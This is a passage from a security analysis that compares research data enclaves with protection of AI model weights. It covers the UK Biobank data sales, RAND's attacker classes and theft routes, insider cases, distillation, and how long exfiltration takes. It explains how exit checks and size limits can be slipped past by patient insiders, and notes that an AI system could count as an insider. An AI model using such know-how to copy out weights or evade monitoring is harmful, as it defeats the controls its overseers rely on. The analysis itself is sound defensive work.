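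The case is evidence about an enclave without output checking, where the whole defence rested on vetting, a label on the original files and a promise, so it doesn't show that output checking fails. The committee goes further and says that once checks are in place the incident "should no longer be possible". That is fair for a table with 500,000 rows, which any checker would stop. But a checker doesn't know who is using the account. UK Biobank had already added a second login step after earlier alerts about suspicious activity. That step stops someone who has stolen a password, but not someone whose colleague reads out the code.

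Detection was weaker still. The independent risk expert the committee appointed wrote that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sale without the anonymous email. None of UK Biobank's several controls for finding its data in public places had picked up the listings. The platform's supplier checks for unusual downloads only after they have happened. If a thief had kept the data instead of offering it for sale, the download logs would have been the only evidence for UK Biobank to find.

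### Closing and reopening the platform

UK Biobank suspended all access on 23 April and ended all running analyses. In *A message to our participants*, the chief executive, Sir Rory Collins, promised a strict limit on the size of files that could leave the platform and a daily check of exports for suspicious behaviour.

The limit relies on the difference in size between results and records. A table with a hundred characters on each of 500,000 people takes up about 50 megabytes, while a table of regression results takes a few kilobytes. A limit between the two lets the results through and stops the bulk copy. It is much less use against someone patient, like the group in Hafner and colleagues' account who downloaded a dataset in pieces over several months. The daily check would have to catch him, by noticing many small files from one account. (A later section takes up what a size limit can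 do for weights, which are far larger.)

By June UK Biobank no longer considered the limit sufficient. The committee said that the platform would stay shut until a person or an automated system checked outputs. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) then announced a phased return from September. At first researchers would be able to analyse data but not download anything. Later in the year staff would check a limited number of outputs by hand, and an automated system would follow by early 2027. Projects received a six-month extension.

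The platform had not reopened by the end of September. According to a November article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins wrote on 22 October that an independent cybersecurity firm had confirmed that the platform met security requirements. UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the British government and the national bodies that control the health data. Caixin adds that UK Biobank will examine the identity, qualifications and data handling of researchers and institutions, and look more actively for violations. The value of the firm's confirmation depends on which attacker the firm had in mind, and "meets security requirements" doesn't identify one.

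SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* lists the new measures: manual output checks, mandatory two-factor login, a 15-minute inactivity timeout, and restrictions on data transfers. The article misleadingly calls the April event an "attack", and UK Biobank's press team had spent April asking newspapers to remove the word "hacked". The University of Manchester has since invited its users to a meeting on 16 December about the staged reopening.

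Leaving out the output check harmed honest users. Tens of thousands of them lost access for more than half a year because of a handful of dishonest ones, and researchers wrote to UK Biobank about the thesis deadlines, conference papers and funded projects they would miss.

### Data in public code repositories

Careless analysts caused most of UK Biobank's earlier data exposures. Scientific journals commonly require researchers to publish the code behind their results, so researchers post it on GitHub or a similar site. If the code or its folder contains data, participants' records go online too, and anyone can copy them before somebody notices.

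The Guardian reported on these exposures on 14 March 2026. In reply, Collins (2026) told participants that researchers had added the data unintentionally, and that UK Biobank had no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. But in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute said that the data had leaked publicly "hundreds of times in the past year", and that two facts about a participant can be enough to find the right record. The Guardian's demonstration did not change UK Biobank's count of zero, because the volunteer had cooperated. That count covers only cases UK Biobank knows about, while Rocher was describing what someone could do with the files.

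UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* now requires researchers to run an audit tool on new code before posting it and to register their public repository accounts. These measures are sensible for people who want to comply, but they wouldn't hinder someone who meant to leak the data.

The underlying cause is the old download arrangement. The committee gives these rough figures for the copies outside UK Biobank's control:

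- About 1,500 research institutions had permission to download data before August 2024.
- About 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted theirs, although their agreements have expired.
- About 200 have exemptions that let them keep downloaded data for now.
- About 1,200 projects still held downloads in April 2026, and the last of them should end by April 2027.

The committee expects the GitHub problem to disappear once the data stays on the platform, because researchers can't post files they don't have. This is the strongest argument for enclaves in this episode. Letting data out led to hundreds of accidental leaks, and an enclave with a working exit check would have prevented most of them without having to catch anyone.

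The problems of careless insiders and state thieves overlap. A foreign intelligence service doesn't need to attack UK Biobank if a doctoral student has put a table of its data on GitHub. Controls against carelessness therefore also give some protection against states, because they close the easiest way in.

### An enclave that held

In contrast, according to a critic, medConfidential, in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), a project in NHS England's secure data environment trained an AI model on patient records and was then paused for breaking the rules. The team had not asked anyone to check any outputs, so nothing had left the environment.

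medConfidential uses this to attack the project's public claims of success, for which, it argues, there could be no evidence if no results had come out. For the security of enclaves the lesson is more favourable. A team broke the rules, and by every account the data stayed where it was. The breach was one of purpose, by people who believed in their research, and the operator could stop the work because it was happening on the operator's own machines. Under data release it could only have written a letter.

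The group also wants large models to stay in the environment where they are trained, because a file of many gigabytes may contain patient data in a form that nobody can check. Ritchie and Tilbrook, who came from the opposite side of the field, had much the same worry.

### Theft of health records by states

States are interested in what health data enclaves hold, so a lack of interest doesn't explain why the enclaves were built with little thought for state attackers. The Nigerian news site The Whistler notes in its coverage of the sale that the US government regards large collections of medical and genetic records as strategically valuable and believes that China gathers them for its own security. The site also repeats an earlier finding that one in five successful applications to UK Biobank came from China, some of them from researchers linked to the genomics company BGI.

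States, or groups that appear to work for them, have also stolen records from health insurers. In 2014 an employee at a subsidiary of the American insurer Anthem opened a phishing email, and over the following year intruders took the records of nearly 79 million people. State insurance regulators concluded in 2017, with medium confidence, that the attacker was acting for a foreign government. In 2019 the US Justice Department charged members of a hacking group based in China over the breach, but did not allege that a government had directed them. The stolen records contained names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and employment details, and Anthem found no sign that the intruders had taken diagnoses or claims.

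The case of SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public hospitals, is clearer. In the summer of 2018 attackers copied the personal details of 1.5 million patients and the outpatient prescriptions of about 160,000. They searched repeatedly for the records of the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong. Singapore's government concluded that the attackers were an advanced group of the kind usually linked to a state, but declined to name the state. A public inquiry found that they had entered the network in 2017, about ten months before they took anything. They reached the records through Citrix servers, which let staff run programs on a distant machine, much as an enclave's remote desktop does.

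Neither theft involved a research enclave. The kind of data that enclaves hold explains this better than strong defenses do. The Anthem and SingHealth files included names. Someone who wants to know what medicine a prime minister takes, or where a government employee lives, learns little from a table that replaces names with codes and dates of birth with years. Removing names therefore makes an enclave a poor target for that purpose, regardless of its security. Genetic data is an exception, because a population's genomes are useful for research and industry without names.

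The lack of known thefts from enclaves is also weak evidence because an intelligence service could copy an enclave's tables, keep quiet, and never be detected. UK Biobank found its thieves because they advertised. The SingHealth attackers sold nothing, and an administrator caught them when he noticed strange queries running against the database. UK Biobank's committee seems to accept that this is an open question. It notes that states have attacked healthcare organisations, and although no such attack played a part in April's events, it ordered an outside review of whether UK Biobank's systems could withstand hacking.

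### Rules that exclude countries

Governments have responded to other states' interest in health data mainly by restricting who may apply for it. In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health closed its controlled-access data repositories to institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. A Justice Department rule that took effect the same month forbids or restricts transactions that would give those countries, or companies and people tied to them, bulk sensitive data about Americans. "Bulk" means data on more than 100 people for human genomes and more than 10,000 for health records. The rule applies even to coded, anonymised or encrypted data, so the US government doesn't regard the absence of names as enough protection, which was the reassurance UK Biobank gave its volunteers.

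Britain has been more permissive. UK Biobank admits institutions from any country that complies with international regulations and isn't under British, American or European sanctions. China qualifies, and in 2019 senior figures from two of UK Biobank's funders attended a meeting in Beijing to encourage Chinese researchers to use the data. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) set out what the government expects of organisations that make such data available to approved users.

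A country ban works at the application stage, by checking the applicant's location and ownership against a list. It would have prevented the sales on Xianyu, because Chinese hospitals would have had no accounts for anyone to borrow. It would also have excluded every honest Chinese researcher, presumably including the one who sent the email.

The ban doesn't stop attackers who never apply for access, such as those who breached SingHealth. It also doesn't stop a researcher whom a state has recruited at a British or American university, because his address is in a permitted country. The Justice Department's rule goes a little further than the health institutes' ban, as it allows some restricted transactions only if the American company meets set security requirements. But those requirements are meant to keep a foreign supplier, employee or investor away from the data, and a hospital that has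 none of these doesn't have to meet them.

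## Listing the attackers who want model weights

A ban on certain countries affects only people who apply for access. Anyone protecting model weights also has to consider attackers who don't apply. They need to know what each attacker can spend, what access each starts with, and which of them the defences won't stop. Enclave documents seldom set this out. For AI, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is a good place to start. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", numbered OC1 to OC5.

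### Five classes of attacker

RAND describes each class by the operation it could mount against one target. The class names are only examples, and the figures take precedence over them. The last column shows how many of the 38 routes to the weights each class has a better than 60% chance of using successfully, according to RAND's scores.

| Class | Staff | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with | Routes above 60% |
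|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | 0 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | 2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; an insider has much less money and skill, but has access | 13 |
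| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the resources of a state | 18 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | $1 billion | The same, built up over decades | 29 |

An OC4 operation costs ten times as much as an OC3 one, but the larger difference is that a government backs the attacker and can provide legal cover and intercept communications. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 is for the few targets such a state cares about most.

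On RAND's scale, the group that spent ten months inside SingHealth's network before copying anything probably belongs in OC4. The people who sold UK Biobank's data on Xianyu had the skills of OC1, but RAND would put them in OC3 because they were using a colleague's access. Tier 3 of the Turing design, which is used for most personal data, is meant to stop OC1, OC2 and the weaker part of OC3.

OC3 is an awkward class because it combines a gang of ten professionals who have no access with a single employee who has plenty. RAND groups them because a defender has to invest about as much to stop either, though it acknowledges that the measures only partly overlap. The two are very different for an enclave, where most of the controls deal with approved researchers, who already have access.

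RAND acknowledges that it combines funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure into one scale. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which concerns the misuse of openly published models, separates some of these. It treats infrastructure as what an attacker controls today, and money as what they could buy. The gap between the two has grown since RAND wrote, because attackers can now buy AI labour. The taxonomy cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute which found that AI systems succeed at more hacking tasks when they can generate more text. One person with $10,000 may therefore be able to do more in 2026 than RAND assumed for OC2 in 2024.

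### How RAND scored 38 routes to the weights

RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to get closer to a model's weights, in nine groups. Some are familiar, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password or exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribery, tampering with a supplier's equipment, or reading signals that leak from a computer. For each one, the researchers looked for a real attack that had used it. If they found none, they included it only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several testified to attacks that had never become public.

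They interviewed 32 people:

- 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security
- 6 government security specialists
- 6 security experts from industry
- 4 independent AI experts who had worked at such companies
- 2 specialists in insider threats

The experts first estimated how feasible each attack route was for each class of attacker. The researchers then showed them draft scores, invited corrections, and held workshops where the experts could argue with one another. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The final scores are rounded judgements of where expert opinion centred, and the researchers overruled an expert only where known attacks contradicted the expert's view.

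A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so that 5 means more than 80%. Two routes that involve people show how the scores work:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or otherwise winning over an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting one's own candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

On these figures, a criminal gang can probably bribe someone at the target but probably can't plant someone there, while a top-priority state operation can very likely do both. A planted insider closely resembles the infiltrator whom Arenas and colleagues expected at Tier 4. RAND estimates that the best-equipped states have more than an 80% chance of placing one, and the Turing design approves new team members at Tier 4 the same way as at Tier 3.

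These percentages are for a hypothetical average technology company with basic security, so a well-defended laboratory should do better than they suggest. An attack also counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if he never reaches them. Suppose a theft takes five independent steps and a state has an 80% chance at each. The state would have about a one-in-three chance of stealing the weights in a single attempt, and about a 70% chance if it could make three attempts.

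Low scores can also understate the risk from repeated attempts. RAND adds a defence to a security level only when the matching class scores above 1 on the relevant route. A route with a 10% chance of success scores 1, but ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. RAND notes this effect, but its scores are for a single operation.

The scores for insiders are less clear. RAND says a score reflects the most capable actor in the class for that route, but a note under the table refers to an arbitrary actor. This difference hardly matters in most classes, but in OC3, where the 4 for bribery must describe a gang, readers can't tell from the scores how well a lone dishonest researcher would do.

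### What expert judgement can show

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about the strongest attackers, OC4 and OC5, and about physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment of people. Someone copying an enclave would most need the scores in these areas, because the Turing design and the Five Safes literature offer the least help there, but the experts' disagreement also makes these scores the least reliable.

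The 32 experts agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Their agreement deserves some weight because only two of them specialised in insider threats, but it doesn't show how often insider attacks happen.

RAND's researchers think their estimates are more likely to be too low than too high. Most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts told them that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States have also used kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else thought of them. The price of an attack is misleading too, since a state that has already built its tools pays little to use them again. These are good reasons, though readers can't check the claim about secret attacks.

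The study gives different counts of the routes that only states can manage, with eight in the text, "about a dozen" in a summary figure, and nine in the table that score 1 for OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. On any of these counts, a strong gang can do most of what a state can do, with lower odds of success, and a smaller set of methods is available only to states.

A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), supports the concern about people. It applies the same five classes to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, drawing on 20 experts consulted around a workshop in May 2025. Their top concern was the recruitment and manipulation of people. Several routes that rely on the defender's mistakes, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, looked feasible even for amateurs. The panel's ranking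 doesn't transfer directly to model weights, because a person can pass on know-how in a conversation but weights are files of several terabytes. Some security planners now also count the AI system itself as a possible insider.

### Which attackers the laboratories say they will stop

RAND's classes let a laboratory make a claim that outsiders can assess, such as "we expect to stop OC3 but not OC4". Anthropic has come close to making such a claim. In May 2025 it applied its ASL-3 Standard, a set of protections for more dangerous models, to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Anthropic described the security half of the standard as protecting the weights against non-state attackers. The written standard also covered state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, along with about ten non-state groups that have the resources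 of a state.

That month Anthropic also changed which insiders the standard covers. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but Anthropic says version 2.2 of its policy excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones. The company called this a minor revision, but it is a large one for an enclave, because the standard no longer covers any skilled insider, even one working alone, or any insider recruited by a state, even a clumsy one. Culnane and colleagues worried about both kinds of approved researcher.

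Anthropic said it left out the strongest attackers because it expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. That is reasonable if the danger is that a thief uses the model to build a weapon, but it doesn't cover a state that wants the weights because they would be valuable to its own AI companies.

These exclusions come from an earlier version of the policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. In explaining the change, the company acknowledged that some safeguards are difficult for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, is built around a safety roadmap and risk reports, with notes on the ASL levels in an appendix. Anyone relying on the company's protection would need to check which attackers Anthropic assumes in its latest risk report.

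OpenAI has made a much broader claim. After the bugging case described below, it said publicly that its security programme is designed to protect against attackers "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states" (quoted in the L.A. Times' *Here's what we know about the man*, 2026). OpenAI didn't claim that the programme would succeed, and a short public statement can't include a full adversary model, but the statement lists no attacker that the programme might fail to stop.

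A critic had raised this problem a year earlier in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's main safety policy, asking OpenAI to state which attackers it did and did not plan to withstand and citing Anthropic's policy as the inspiration. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its own policy again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also has a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a section on managing security risk.

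Another way to declare a scope is to cite one of RAND's security levels, each of which is meant to stop the attacker class of the same number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies, describes a policy that sets security for dangerous misuse at a level "generally aligned with RAND SL 2". The review objects that "generally aligned" is vague and that RAND's definition of the level, a system that can "likely" stop most such attackers, gives no probability for "likely".

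RAND's SL2 is meant to stop OC2, a single capable hacker with $10,000. RAND leaves insiders out of its threat model, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. So a developer who promises SL2 has left insiders, criminal syndicates and states out of that promise without naming them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks companies to be more explicit. Companies may sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories with the most capable models to define a "security goal" that specifies which attackers their protections should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who aren't states, and any other attackers the company expects. It therefore has to cover states only if the company expects attacks from them.

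The code therefore improves on the Five Safes, which don't specify whom the data must be protected from. But a company can still decide that it doesn't expect an attack by a state, and "insider" can mean a bored employee or a trained spy. An outside reader would want the goal to specify the insider's skill, his access and whether someone is paying him.

### Three cases

Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023 after the company had sent it to approved researchers. RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, or two on a broader count. The second leak was of a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed it in January 2024.

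The leaker needed a copy of the files but no money or skill, so he needed less than even an OC1 attacker is assumed to have. An enclave would have prevented this leak, because the researchers would never have held the files. The leak is the closest counterpart in AI to the exposure of UK Biobank data on GitHub, and the strongest case for keeping weights in an enclave instead of releasing them to researchers.

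**Linwei Ding, 2022 to 2026.** Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential information about the computing systems it uses to train AI. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, more than 1,000 of them according to the indictment. The files covered the design of Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and a custom networking component, but nobody accused him of taking model weights.

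According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors told the court that a Chinese start-up had meanwhile offered him the post of chief technology officer, and that he later founded another, which proposed to build systems for training large models. They also said that an intern used his Google badge while he was in China, so that he seemed to be in the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade secret convictions stand, and in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months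 in prison. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

Ding resembles the research group that downloaded a statistical dataset piece by piece over several months, but he was stealing. He had a real job and a legitimate reason to see the files, and he kept uploading for about a year. His case also shows why an adversary model shouldn't depend on proving who is behind an insider. A court with subpoenas, witnesses and an 11-day trial could not establish that Ding meant to serve a government, so a security team watching an account is unlikely to distinguish "state-compromised" insiders from the rest.

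**The recording device at OpenAI, 2026.** This case has not come to trial, and some of what follows is alleged. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, in a conference room that executives used, including for briefings with government officials. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The criminal complaint, as described in The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), alleges that he planned to place more devices and had asked about meeting rooms and calendars. It also mentions a bag containing a similar device and his identification. Prosecutors allege that he used AI chatbots to help build and conceal the recorder.

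A former OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and his trial starts on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*). Prosecutors have said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. They haven't charged him with espionage, and his lawyer denies that he was acting for a foreign power.

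OpenAI reported that "at this time" it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A microphone can't record terabytes of weights, so one would expect no weight theft even if every allegation is true. Conversations can reveal know-how, though. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat listening devices as a primary threat to know-how but only a preparatory step towards stealing weights. Someone listening to that room might hear who has access to the weights or when a system moves, and either would help a later thief. The room had no security camera when the device was placed there.

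No state stole secret weights in any of the three cases. The leakers and suspects all started with legitimate access or received the files from someone who had it. This supports the enclave designers' focus on insiders but contradicts their view that those insiders mean well, since Ding, at least, knew he was stealing.

### Why so few thefts of weights are publicly known

Thefts of model weights may be rare. Models worth a major operation to steal have existed for only a few years, and few companies have them. RAND expects the files' large size to make unauthorised copying easier to notice. A state may also have cheaper ways to get what it wants, such as hiring people who know how to train a model or using a good published model.

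Thefts may happen without outsiders noticing. The LLaMA leak became known because someone posted the model online. An intelligence service could instead run a stolen model on its own machines, and the owner would still have the original.

If nobody has publicly documented a state stealing a leading model's weights, that is only weak evidence that no state has done so. By the same 95% bound that applied to the 6,000 enclave visits, the expected number of publicly documented thefts could still be as high as three. If half of all such thefts became public, there could have been up to about six, and if one in ten did, up to about 30. These are upper limits, and zero fits equally well. The bound depends almost entirely on the share of thefts that becomes public, and the experts RAND interviewed think this share is very small for the best-resourced state attacks.

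RAND lists serious breaches at American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which spend heavily on security. In the Microsoft case, the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code, which, like model weights, is valuable and needed by many employees. Capable thieves have probably taken an interest in weights too, though the larger size of the files may have protected them so far.

The lack of public reports of states stealing model weights doesn't justify leaving states out of an adversary model for weights, nor does it show that they have succeeded. The reasons to include them are the capabilities RAND describes, their past attacks on other targets, including health insurers and hospitals, and the value of the weights. Leaks by approved recipients are publicly documented, so a laboratory can use evidence from those cases to plan for them.

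### Distillation: copying a model by questioning it

An attacker can also get part of a model's value without access to the weights. In distillation, he opens accounts like any customer, asks the model many questions in the areas he cares about, and trains his own model to produce similar answers. His model has different weights but some of the original's ability. If the service also reveals the probability of each possible next word, each answer is more useful for training because it shows how close the alternatives were.

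The questions can be cheap. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). At that rate, a million answers of a thousand tokens each would cost less than $5,000, which a lone professional in OC2 could afford. Customers pay more than the running cost, and the attacker still needs a decent model of his own, the computers to train it, and enough accounts to avoid notice.

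Despite this, RAND gave distillation modest scores: 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3 and OC4, and 3 for OC5. RAND marked the scores for AI-specific attacks as likely to change quickly, and most experts agreed that they were very unsure of them. The scores make sense if success means matching the whole model, but a rival who wants only its programming skill, for example, needs much less. RAND treats "model extraction", recovering the weights themselves from a model's answers, as a separate and slightly harder route.

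AI companies already regard distillation as a commercial threat. In January 2025 OpenAI accused a Chinese competitor, DeepSeek, of using its models' output for distillation, and claimed to have evidence.

Distillation resembles the repeated queries that PeQES, the survey platform, prevents by running each script only once. A company that sells access to its model can't impose that limit, because its business is answering questions. An enclave around the weights doesn't help either, because this attacker uses the public service. But an approved researcher inside the enclave might take out large numbers of answers and probabilities as research results, so the enclave's exit check also has to consider distillation.

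### An adversary model for weights

For weights, the statement that enclave documents lack could look like this:

| Attacker | Access at the start | Means | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless or generous recipient | Approved use of the model, or a copy | None needed | Convenience, or a wish to share |
| Dishonest employee or researcher | Legitimate access to the weights or the systems around them | Little money, good knowledge of the controls | Money, a better job, a company of his own |
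| User of someone else's account | An honest researcher's login or laptop | From OC1 upwards | Whatever the account can reach |
| Criminal syndicate | None, but it can bribe or threaten staff | OC3 | Sale or ransom |
| State working from outside | None, but it can attack suppliers and networks | OC4 or OC5 | Its own use of the model, in secret |
| State working through a person | A recruited insider, or a candidate it has placed | OC4 or OC5 behind someone with legitimate access | The same |
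| Rival who distils | An ordinary customer's account | OC2 may be enough to collect answers | A cheaper competing model |

The two rows for malicious insiders need separate treatment, although both kinds of insider may appear to act the same way inside the enclave. A dishonest researcher acting alone has to work out how to evade the exit check himself. One who works for a state can have a hundred specialists prepare his files, and he may not need to take the weights out himself if he can plug in a device that lets others do it.

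The threat model also leaves out some attackers. The largest omission is the laboratory's own government, which can use legal orders or force. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state acting secretly, and warns that weights will be much harder for companies to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power domestically. The table doesn't cover a military takeover of a data centre, which RAND scores at only 2 even for OC5. It also leaves out people who want to damage or alter a model and those who misuse it through the ordinary service, because neither group needs to steal the weights.

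## Comparing what a thief gains and how much must be copied

How hard an attacker tries depends on what he would gain, and a thief would gain very different things from a table of patient records than from the weights of a leading model. The weights can also be thousands of times larger, so they take far longer to copy, and a defender can lengthen that time by limiting how much data leaves the building each day.

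### What each asset is worth to a thief

| | Table of health records | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | The patients, then the operator | The developer, and anyone the thief uses the model against |
| Is a part useful? | Yes, one row may be enough | Hardly, unless the part is most of the model |
| Can anyone undo the loss? | No, and patients can't change their histories | No, but the developer can train a better model |
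| How fast does the value fall? | Over decades | Over months or a few years |
| What does the thief need? | A laptop, and other facts that put names to rows | Expensive chips and the model's architecture |

Patients bear most of the harm from a stolen dataset, although they have no control over its security. Stolen weights hurt the developer first but also put outsiders at risk. Anthropic warns in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that a thief could question an unmonitored copy for as long as a harmful project takes. In both cases, an operator who spends on security only what its own losses would justify will spend too little.

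The thief gains roughly what the developer spent. In 2024 RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models date from 2023, and those figures are now a poor guide to the cost of a leading model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) says that each new generation has needed exponentially more computing. The thief also saves the cost of collecting the data and working out the training methods.

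A thief who wants to know about one patient needs only that patient's row of the epidemiologist's table, which is a few hundred bytes. A language model passes text through all its layers in order, so a copy with half the layers missing produces nonsense. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, which is reasonable if the thief wants to run it.

However, some secrets near the weights are small, so the size of the weights doesn't protect them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a few lines of code can contain a valuable training technique. An encryption key is typically 32 bytes long, and it is worth as much as the model to a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights.

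Nobody can recall copied model weights or health data. After a theft, an AI laboratory can fix the weakness and train a new model, which leaves the thief with an ageing one. A hospital can also fix the weakness, but its next dataset will contain the same patients' genomes and past diagnoses.

Model weights lose value to a thief as others publish equally capable models. If an equally good open model appears *L* months after a closed one, and the thief needs *T* months to finish copying, the advantage lasts at most *L* − *T* months. RAND accepts that there is no point in guarding particular copies of a model once its developer has published it.

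People disagree about how far open models trail the strongest closed ones. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes the open model GLM 5.3 as being as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation, but gives no test results. On Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, GLM 5.3 scored 45 in September 2026, and the strongest closed models had scored 53 earlier that month. The eight-point gap is real, but it doesn't translate directly into months. The calculations below use one year as a cautious, illustrative value for the useful life of stolen weights.

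There are two reasons not to rely on a stolen model losing its value as open models catch up. First, a model that can help someone build a weapon stays dangerous until an equally dangerous one is freely available, and open models may lag further behind in that field than in general ability. Second, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* expects more of the value of leading models to come from doing AI research inside the laboratory. A thief who uses a stolen model to develop its successor could turn a lead of a few months into a lasting one.

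According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the architecture (the arrangement of the layers) to run the model. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights because it is small and many engineers need to know it, and RAND says a thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights. Computing power is therefore the main obstacle. A 1-terabyte (TB) model must fit in the memory of the chips that run it, which takes at least ten chips if each holds, for illustration, 100 gigabytes (GB). A state or rival company could easily get that many, and an individual could rent them or sell the weights instead.

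### When punishment deters a thief

Economists who study crime use a simple condition for deterrence. A theft doesn't pay when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the thief's chance of being caught, *F* is what the punishment would cost him (in money, with lost earnings and time in prison included), and *G* is what he gains. All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| Thief | Gain (*G*) | Chance of capture (*p*) | Penalty (*F*) | *p* × *F* | Deterred? |
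|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who sells a dataset | $20,000 | 10% | $500,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Employee who sells weights | $20 million | 50% | $10 million | $5 million | No |
| Agent whose state shields him | $200,000 | 90% | $10,000 | $9,000 | No |

The analyst's career is worth more than the data, so even a modest chance of capture is enough to deter him. Enclaves rely on this when they make researchers sign agreements and record what they do. But if he works through a colleague's account and believes that his chance of capture is only 2%, the expected penalty falls to $10,000, which is less than his gain. In two of the three UK Biobank sales, the culprit did use a colleague's account, although nobody has established how he weighed the risk.

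Better detection alone can't deter the employee who sells weights. Even if the laboratory were certain to catch him, he would lose $10 million to the penalty and keep the $20 million from the sale. If he also forfeits that money when caught, the condition becomes *p* × (*F* + *G*) > *G*, and the laboratory has to catch him more than two times in three. Real penalties can be much lower than the one in the table. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who stole trade secrets, was sentenced to just under a year in prison.

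The gain from stealing weights may also be rising. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report says that each legitimate route the company closes, for instance by checking customers' identities or making distillation harder, makes theft more attractive by comparison.

The agent in the last row doesn't mind if the victim identifies him, because his own government won't arrest him. A state can also change every term of the condition for a recruited insider, by paying him more, helping him hide the theft and offering him a home afterwards. Sanctions might deter the state, but only if someone discovers the theft and can show who was behind it.

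Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in one layer of a model to record when and where that copy was made. The label survived further training, and adding it took a tenth of a second. If each server's copy had its own label, a laboratory that found its model in use elsewhere could tell which copy had leaked. They didn't test whether a thief who knew about the label could remove it. The label helps only if the stolen model turns up somewhere the laboratory can examine it.

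The condition applies only to people who weigh the consequences, so it doesn't cover the researcher who takes data home to meet a deadline. The remedy for her is to make the safe way to work easy, but the defender has to make the theft itself harder for the employee and the agent.

### How long a copy takes

The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. A table with 100 values for each of 500,000 people, at four bytes a value, takes up 200 megabytes (MB), one five-thousandth as much.

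| Rate | 1 TB of weights | 200 MB table |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-centre link, 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 0.16 seconds |
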